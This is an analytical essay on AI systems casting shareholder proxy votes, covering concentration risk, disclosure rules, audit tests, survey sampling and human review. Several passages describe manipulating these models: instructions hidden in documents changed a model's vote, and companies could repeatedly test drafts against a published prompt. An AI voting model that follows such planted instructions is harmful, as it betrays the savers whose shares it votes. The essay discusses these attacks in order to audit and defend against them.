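Bakker and colleagues tested the system on votes from 2020 to 2024, after training it on earlier ones. They used only fairly close votes, for two reasons. If everyone expects a proposal to pass, the share price reflects the result before the meeting. Also, chance largely determines whether a very close proposal gets 49% or 51%, so companies where one narrowly passes should otherwise be similar to companies where one narrowly fails. A difference in their returns is therefore more likely to come from the vote.

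When a vote's result matched the system's recommendation, returns were an average of 0.97 percentage points higher across six versions of the test. The difference was 1.51 points for the 181 votes within 2.5 points of the majority threshold, but only 0.47 points in the widest sample of 2,053 votes. Returns were not clearly higher when results matched the recommendations of ISS or Glass Lewis, although the researchers had to infer those recommendations from institutions' voting records.

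Companies where the result matched the system's recommendation also had faster growth in sales, profit margins and productivity the next year. The 13-percentage-point gap in returns after 180 trading days deserves less weight because it comes from only some of those 181 very close votes. The study can't show much about the great majority of ballot items, which aren't close, and managers don't know beforehand which votes will be close. When Bakker and colleagues selected votes that a model predicted would be close, the gains remained positive but weren't statistically significant in every version.

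An AI system's votes depend heavily on the goal it is given. In these close votes, the share-price system supported 12% of shareholder proposals, while ISS supported 91%. Llama, following ISS's rules, supported 82% in Lee and Souther's broader sample. A manager could buy either kind of system as an "AI proxy advisor," but the two would cast opposite votes on most shareholder proposals.

Voting to raise a company's share price can hurt savers financially as well as conflict with their values. If investors expect a shareholder vote to stop a company's profitable pollution, its share price should fall, so the system would oppose the proposal. It would do this even if the pollution cost other companies in the same index fund more than it earned the polluter. Three days of trading also can't reflect benefits that investors take longer to recognise.

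The system also has to recommend a vote for or against a proposal that hardly matters financially. If it predicts that a report on political spending would raise the share price by a hundredth of a percentage point, it recommends a vote in favour, even though a difference that small is probably prediction error. Savers' values would be a better basis for such a vote.

Bakker and colleagues present their system as a benchmark for measuring the cost of other goals, not as a prescription for how shareholders should vote. A fund could use it to give savers a rough estimate of what a vote might cost before asking whether they would accept the loss.

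### If a few models vote much of the market

On December 3, SEC chairman Paul Atkins complained that a few proxy advisors had gained outsized influence over companies without owning shares. EconoTimes reports that he urged managers to rely less on any single source of voting advice. Language models could create the same dependence again. Estin and colleagues expect that most small and medium-sized institutions that want AI support will use the same public chatbots, and that large managers will build their own systems on the major developers' models. Hall imagines three systems controlling 80% of proxy votes in five years. This scenario is not a forecast based on data, but ISS and Glass Lewis show how concentrated the market for voting advice can become.

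Managers that use the same language model don't have to vote the same way, because the model can apply a different policy for each manager, or even for each fund. Paul, Weiss' *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* suggests that funds run by the same manager could increasingly vote differently. The law firm expects this would leave companies with fewer predictable "house votes". If managers wrote detailed policies based on what their savers want, votes could become more varied than they are now, even if every manager used the same model.

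That variety would disappear wherever the policies were vague. Managers with different general principles could end up with the same default vote on an unfamiliar proposal, and switching models could reverse it. When given no rules, Llama and Qwen differed by 79 percentage points in how often they supported proposals. A developer could also shift many managers' votes at once by updating a model, without anyone deciding to change a policy.

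The other danger is that different managers' systems make the same mistakes. Suppose ten managers of equal size each use a system that misreads one proposal in twenty. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that more than half of the systems misread the same proposal is about three in a million. If all ten managers use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each of them, the chance is one in twenty. The average number of wrong votes is the same in both cases, but shared mistakes are far more likely to change results. Real systems would fall between these cases, because different models learn from much of the same text.

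Companies and activists would also find it easier to influence votes. Instead of persuading many stewardship teams, they could test their arguments on the few models used for voting and publish the most persuasive version. They already lobby ISS and Glass Lewis, but those firms employ analysts who know they are being lobbied and can ask questions.

Conflicts of interest would also remain. A manager who used Gemini would rely on Google's model to vote at Alphabet, Google's parent company, including on its directors and on proposals about its AI. The manager could use another developer's model for those votes, but many other large technology companies have invested in AI developers or compete with them.

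A market that relied on a few models could also lose some of the research those models now use. The chatbots in Estin and colleagues' test cited ISS and Glass Lewis more often than any other reason for their recommendations. If managers stop paying for that research because a chatbot is cheaper, those two advisors will have less money to produce it. Models would then have to rely more on what companies and their opponents publish about themselves, unless managers pay for independent research some other way.

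## Auditing and disclosing an AI voter

Anyone can look up how an American mutual fund voted, but the public record doesn't show whether software prepared the vote, what instructions the software had or whether the fund's investors would have agreed. An auditor with access to the system could investigate all of this. Publishing everything the auditor saw would help investors and critics, but also people who want to manipulate the votes.

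### What funds and managers already have to publish

American mutual funds and exchange-traded funds report their votes every year on Form N-PX. The form dates from 2003, and the SEC's *Enhanced Reporting of Proxy Votes by Registered Management Investment Companies* (2022) expanded it from July 2024. For each ballot item, a fund now copies the wording from the company's proxy card, assigns it a category, and reports how many shares it voted and how. Funds file the form in a standard machine-readable format, so outsiders can analyse thousands of votes at once.

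A fund also has to report how many shares it had lent out and not recalled, because it can't vote shares that are on loan. If a fund owns 1 million shares and 300,000 are on loan, it can vote only 700,000, however well its AI system reads the proposal. Its investors give up 30% of their votes in exchange for the lending fee.

The report covers the year to June 30 and is due by August 31. A vote in mid-May can go unreported for three and a half months, and a vote on July 1 for fourteen months. The SEC kept this timetable in 2022 partly because more than 60% of votes at Russell 3000 companies take place between April and June. Others had asked for prompt or real-time reporting, and McRitchie and Bloomberg suggested automating it to keep the cost down. Automation should be easy for a manager whose system already logs every vote.

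Large institutional managers also report their say-on-pay votes on the form, but not their other votes. A registered manager must describe its voting policy to clients and tell them how to find out how it voted their shares. If the client is a fund, the fund has that right, not the savers in it. Managers must also keep voting records so that the SEC can check compliance, according to Seward & Kissel's *Revisiting RIA Proxy Voting Responsibilities*.

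The form seems not to have changed in 2026. In April, the SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2026) proposed to continue the existing requirement. The SEC's December guidance restates managers' duty to disclose to their clients all material facts about the relationship. A client could argue that a manager's reliance on a language model is one of those facts.

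Under the European Union's Shareholder Rights Directive, managers and pension funds must either publish an engagement policy and report each year on how they carried it out, including their reasons for the most significant votes, or explain why they don't. Britain has similar rules for managers, and its pension trustees publish a yearly statement about voting. Brutian and Beigi note that the directive also requires proxy advisors to disclose the essential features of their methods and models. A manager's in-house software probably doesn't count as a proxy advisor, so if a manager replaces ISS with its own AI, the public could know less about how it decides its votes.

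Brutian and Beigi also apply the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight to proxy voting. Those rules cover "high-risk" uses, and the Act's list of these uses includes hiring, credit scoring and public elections but doesn't mention shareholder meetings. The pair's April 2026 guide also cites the 2020 UK Stewardship Code, which a new version had replaced in January.

### What the vote record leaves out

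Suppose a fund's filing shows that it voted 1 million shares against a proposal for a report on political spending. The fund's policy may have required that vote, the model may have misread the proposal, or a portfolio manager may have reversed the model's recommendation. The entry would look the same in each case, and it wouldn't show what the fund's investors wanted. If the fund suddenly began opposing such proposals, an outsider couldn't tell whether the manager had rewritten the prompt, the developer had updated the model, or the proposals had become more demanding.

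Form N-PX has optional space for comments on a single vote or on the fund's voting in general. A manager could use it to name the model, link to the prompt and mark the votes that people changed.

*Pilot Service* shows how specific such a disclosure can be. It identifies the exact release of Llama 3.3 that it runs, the numerical precision and the versions of the supporting software. But it also allows the model's answers to vary and warns that the same proposal may get different recommendations, so someone with all the published details might still fail to reproduce a particular recommendation.

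To make a vote reproducible, a manager would also have to save the documents the model read, its settings and its answer. This is especially important if the model runs on its developer's servers, because nobody can rerun the vote once the developer retires that version.

### Six tests for an auditor

A fund's board could commission an audit each year before the spring meetings. The auditor would need access to the system, a record of every recommendation people changed, and a list of the manager's corporate clients.

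| Test | Measure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the written policy | Share of past ballot items on which the system votes as the policy requires, with votes for and against scored separately | A high overall score, but little better than guessing on the rarer answer |
| Stability under rewording | Share of votes that change when a proposal's wording changes but its substance doesn't | More changes than when the system reads the same text twice |
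| Agreement with informed savers | The fund's votes compared with those of a random sample of beneficiaries who have studied the proposals | Votes against a clear majority of the sample on several proposals |
| Equal accuracy across groups | Share of savers' votes that the system predicts correctly, by age, income, education and politics | A gap too large for sampling error to explain |
| Votes at the manager's clients | Support for the board at client companies compared with similar companies | More support at clients under the same policy |
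| Changes by reviewers | Share of recommendations that people change, and share of deliberate errors that they catch | Reviewers approve most of the deliberate errors |

For the policy test, the auditor needs a correct answer for each item. Two people who know the policy could provide these answers by applying it separately, without seeing how the model or the fund voted. The manager's own past votes would be a poor standard because they include its past mistakes. If the two people often disagree, the policy is too vague to test the model against. The items should come from meetings held after the model's training data ends, so that it can't have memorized the results. The auditor should score votes for and votes against separately because, in Lee and Souther's test, supporting every proposal would have matched ISS more often than the model did.

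A system could pass the rewording test by ignoring the text, so the auditor should also make small substantive changes. If a policy supports letting the owners of 10% of the shares call a special meeting but opposes a 5% threshold, changing a proposal's threshold from 10% to 5% should change the vote. The auditor could also hide instructions in some documents, since Hall changed a model's vote that way.

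If the system predicts savers' votes, its accuracy across groups matters. If it is right about 70% of the time and the auditor asks each saver about one proposal, the auditor needs about 650 people in each of two groups to measure the difference in accuracy to within five points. The direction of the errors also matters. A model could be equally accurate for young and old savers but wrongly predict support for the board mostly among the young, which would shift the fund's vote total.

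Conflicts of interest are easier to test for in software than in a committee. The auditor can give the system a client company's ballot papers under an invented name and see whether the vote changes, whereas a committee would probably recognise the company.

Favouritism could also enter when people change the system's recommendations. Suppose the system recommends votes against executive pay at 40 companies whose pension plans the manager runs, and the manager's staff reverse 12 of those recommendations, or 30%. If they reverse only 5% of such recommendations at other companies, the auditor should ask why. Outsiders can't run this check because managers don't usually publish complete client lists.

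The rate at which reviewers change recommendations is hard to interpret alone. Suppose they change 15 out of 3,000. The system may have made 15 mistakes, or it may have made 150 and the reviewers missed 135. To find out, the auditor could add 100 deliberately wrong recommendations and remove them before the votes go out. If the reviewers catch only ten of these, 150 is the better estimate of the system's mistakes.

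### How many savers to ask

To check the fund's votes against savers' informed preferences, the auditor would brief a random sample on a proposal and ask how they would vote. If a fraction *p* of *n* respondents support it, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 1,000 respondents split evenly, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points. In 95 out of 100 such samples, the result would fall within that distance of the true figure for all the fund's investors. The margin is almost the same whether the fund has a hundred thousand investors or ten million. Halving it takes four times as many respondents.

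If 55% of the sample support a proposal that the fund opposed, true support is probably between 52% and 58%, so the fund probably voted against the majority of its investors. If 52% support it, the range is 49% to 55%, and the auditor can't tell whether a majority supported it. An auditor who tests twenty proposals should expect about one estimate to miss by more than the margin of error, so a single bad result is weak evidence.

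Weighting answers by money makes the survey result less precise. Suppose a tenth of the investors hold 60% of the money, as in the earlier political-spending example. If every investor has the same chance of selection, about 100 of the 1,000 respondents will come from that tenth, but their answers will make up 60% of the result. The margin of error grows to about 6 points. The auditor can bring it back to 3 by making each investor's chance of selection proportional to their holdings, as Hart and colleagues propose for investor assemblies.

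The formula covers only random sampling error. At the Dutch pension fund's response rate of 6.1%, the auditor would have to invite more than 16,000 people to get 1,000 answers, and the people who answered might care unusually strongly about the subject. Paying people to respond should help. At $60 each, the amount Park and colleagues paid for a long interview and surveys, 1,000 respondents would cost $60,000. In a $100 billion fund, that is three cents for a saver with $50,000.

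The person who writes the briefing may also influence the answers, so the auditor could commission two briefings from different writers and give each to half the sample. With 500 respondents in each half, a difference of more than about 6 percentage points would suggest that the choice of briefing had affected the answers. In that case, the fund shouldn't treat either half's answers as what its investors would want if they were informed.

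A sample this large could also help correct known errors in the predicted totals. But each respondent could study only a few proposals, so the auditor should choose those proposals at random from the contested items. If the manager chose them, it could pick ones on which it expected savers to agree.

### Whether to publish the policy and the prompt

A saver choosing between two funds needs to know how each will vote, and a general policy often doesn't reveal that. Hall found that small changes in a prompt noticeably affected a model's votes, so publishing the policy without the prompt leaves out part of what determines the votes. In *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (Sadowsky, 2026), a company director similarly argues that AI moves human judgment into the system's design and override rules, where outsiders have more trouble seeing it.

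Publication would also let critics find mistakes the manager had missed. A researcher with the prompt and model version could run thousands of past proposals through the model and look for inconsistencies. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* cites the legal scholar Brandon Garrett, who argues for "glass box" systems that disclose their criteria so that people can contest decisions and correct errors.

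But anyone with the prompt could also test drafts of a proposal until the model voted for one. If each rewrite independently had a 5% chance of turning a vote against into a vote in favour, the chance of at least one success in fifty rewrites would be 92%. A company could do the same with its statement opposing the proposal. Companies and shareholders already write with ISS's published policies in mind, but they can't test fifty drafts on ISS's analysts.

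Some tailoring is harmless. If a fund supports reports on political spending only when they are cheap to produce, and the proposal's author adds a cost limit, the policy has improved the proposal. Tailoring does harm when new wording wins the vote without changing what the company would have to do. A system that does well on the rewording test is much less vulnerable to this, so its manager has less reason to keep the prompt secret. Secrecy also offers limited protection, because a determined company could guess at the prompt by comparing the manager's public votes with the answers of widely available models.

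Political pressure is harder to avoid. An opponent could easily quote a line such as "give weight to climate risk" in a lawsuit or at a congressional hearing. In the coal case, the judge relied partly on the managers' public climate commitments when he let the states' claims proceed. A manager that expected this might publish a bland prompt that committed it to little, leaving more votes to the model's defaults. The system would then be more open but follow savers' values less closely. But a manager that votes other people's shares should have to defend its instructions in public, and a court could order it to hand over a secret prompt anyway.

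A manager could publish its policy and let an auditor examine the prompt in confidence. The auditor would publish all six test results, including the poor ones. Savers would have to trust an auditor paid by the fund or its manager, as they already do with financial accounts. Keeping the prompt confidential would prevent people from tailoring what they write to it, but critics couldn't check it for problems that the auditor hadn't thought of.

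In January, the manager could publish a digital fingerprint of its prompt, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. After the spring meetings, it could publish the prompt itself, and anyone could check that it matched the code. Proposal writers would learn something about next year's prompt, but they couldn't test drafts against the current one. Delayed publication seems better than permanent secrecy for most managers.

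### Reasons after the vote, or notice before it

A language model can write a reason for every vote at almost no cost, and the manager could publish these reasons with the voting record. The stated reason may not be what produced the vote, but readers can still check its facts. If the reason includes the sentence in the proxy statement that it relies on, a saver or company can check whether the quotation is accurate and relevant. Reasons published in August are too late to change a vote in May, but they may prevent the same mistake the next year.

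Sadowsky imagines a company whose chair shares a name with a former executive involved in a scandal elsewhere. An AI system confuses the two and treats the company as riskier just before its directors stand for election. The company learns only the result of the vote, and no general appeals process exists. A human analyst could make the same mistake, but then the company might know whom to contact.

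Advance notice of an AI's vote would give the company a chance to correct the AI's mistakes. Norway's state fund publishes its votes five days before each meeting, with reasons when it votes against the board. When the SEC proposed changes to Form N-PX in 2021, some people asked it to require American funds to notify investors before voting or seek their views first. The SEC declined in its 2022 final rule because it thought both ideas needed further study, but it left funds free to do either.

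Notice also gives companies time to lobby. A commercial manager is more vulnerable to this than Norway's fund, because a company unhappy with an announced vote may be a client whose pension plan the manager runs. The announcement offers some protection, since anyone could see if the manager later changed its vote. Other investors might copy a large manager's announced votes, which would give the manager some of the influence that proxy advisors have now. A manager could limit the extra work by giving notice only of contested items and votes against the board, where a factual mistake is most likely to matter.

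### What a human reviewer can do

A large investor may vote at 6,000 or more meetings in a season, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI and the Future of Proxy Research* (2026), whose author works for a voting-technology company. If each meeting has ten items, ten reviewers working 40 hours a week for twelve weeks would have 4,800 hours for 60,000 items, or less than five minutes each. That is enough time to confirm that a vote matches a simple rule, but not to study a merger. If the system sent them only one item in ten, they would have 48 minutes for each, but nobody would review the other 54,000.

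A reviewer who approves recommendations at this pace contributes little human judgment. Daly said in a speech that AI shouldn't replace that judgment (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes*, 2026). Brutian and Beigi warn of automation bias, people's tendency to defer to software even when it is wrong, and expect this bias to be worst under the time pressure of the spring proxy season.

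Their guide for Glass Lewis suggests that asset managers ask five questions before buying an AI voting system:

- What governs the data that the AI works from?
- What does the person in the process actually do?
- How does the vendor define "investment-grade" data, and does its own data qualify?
- What did the designers build the system to handle, and what falls outside that?
- Who takes over, and who is accountable, when the system reaches its limits?

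They also suggest asking the vendor to describe how it would handle a contested board election outside the United States. The vendor should be able to explain when an analyst steps in, what evidence the analyst checks and what happens if the analyst disagrees with the AI. This is good advice regardless of its source, because a vendor can easily promise "human oversight" but will find it harder to invent a detailed procedure.

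Glass Lewis has a stake in how buyers judge the answers. The guide treats long experience and analysts in many countries as signs of quality, and Glass Lewis has more of both than a new software company or a manager's in-house team. Brutian and Beigi rightly call accuracy rates an incomplete answer, but none of their five questions covers error rates, how often reviewers change a recommendation, or whether savers agree with the votes. A vendor could answer all five in detail and still recommend the wrong vote on many contested items.

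Brutian and Beigi put expert design of the rules ahead of checking the results. The design affects every vote, but only checking the results can show whether the rules work as the experts intended. Glass Lewis itself uses both. Its analysts review the most important findings one by one and watch the rest for unusual patterns, and senior staff can halt an unsuitable system.

Watching for patterns is probably the best use of reviewers' time when there are thousands of routine items. If the system opposed 2% of auditors last week and 12% this week, a reviewer can look for the cause without reading every ballot. For contested items, reviewers could sometimes decide how they would vote before seeing the system's recommendation. This takes longer but keeps the recommendation from influencing them, and the manager could do it for a random sample of a few hundred items each spring.

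### How a saver can object

If a fund uses AI representatives, a saver can correct the information behind a wrong prediction. The manager should confirm the correction and show how it changes the predicted vote. But corrections will mostly come from savers who are already paying attention, so the system will become more accurate for them while its mistakes about everyone else remain. The manager therefore shouldn't treat few complaints as evidence that the predictions are good.

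Opting out is simpler. A saver in Vanguard's programme can switch to another policy, and a fund with AI representatives could let savers replace the AI's prediction with their own vote or one of the standard policies. But if the fund casts all its shares as a block, it still votes the saver's portion with the majority.

Leaving the fund is the strongest protest, but it can be expensive. Suppose the saver with $50,000 in an index fund holds it in an ordinary taxable account, and $20,000 of the balance is gains. At a 15% tax rate, selling would cost $3,000, though the saver may have only $100 invested in the company where the fund cast the vote they object to. Switching funds inside an American retirement account normally avoids the tax, but the employer's plan may not offer another suitable fund. Members of the Dutch retail workers' scheme can't move their pensions.

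A saver can also complain to the manager, the fund's board or the SEC, but a complaint wouldn't normally reverse a vote that the company has already counted. Clients can't sue for damages under the US Investment Advisers Act. British pension members can take a complaint about poor administration to the Pensions Ombudsman, but simply disagreeing with a vote probably wouldn't be enough.

A complaint is much stronger if the saver can show that the fund broke its own published policy. If the policy is to support reports on political spending and the voting record shows a vote against one, the manager has to explain that vote as either an exception or a mistake. A saver has much less evidence of a breach if the fund promises only to vote in investors' "best interests".
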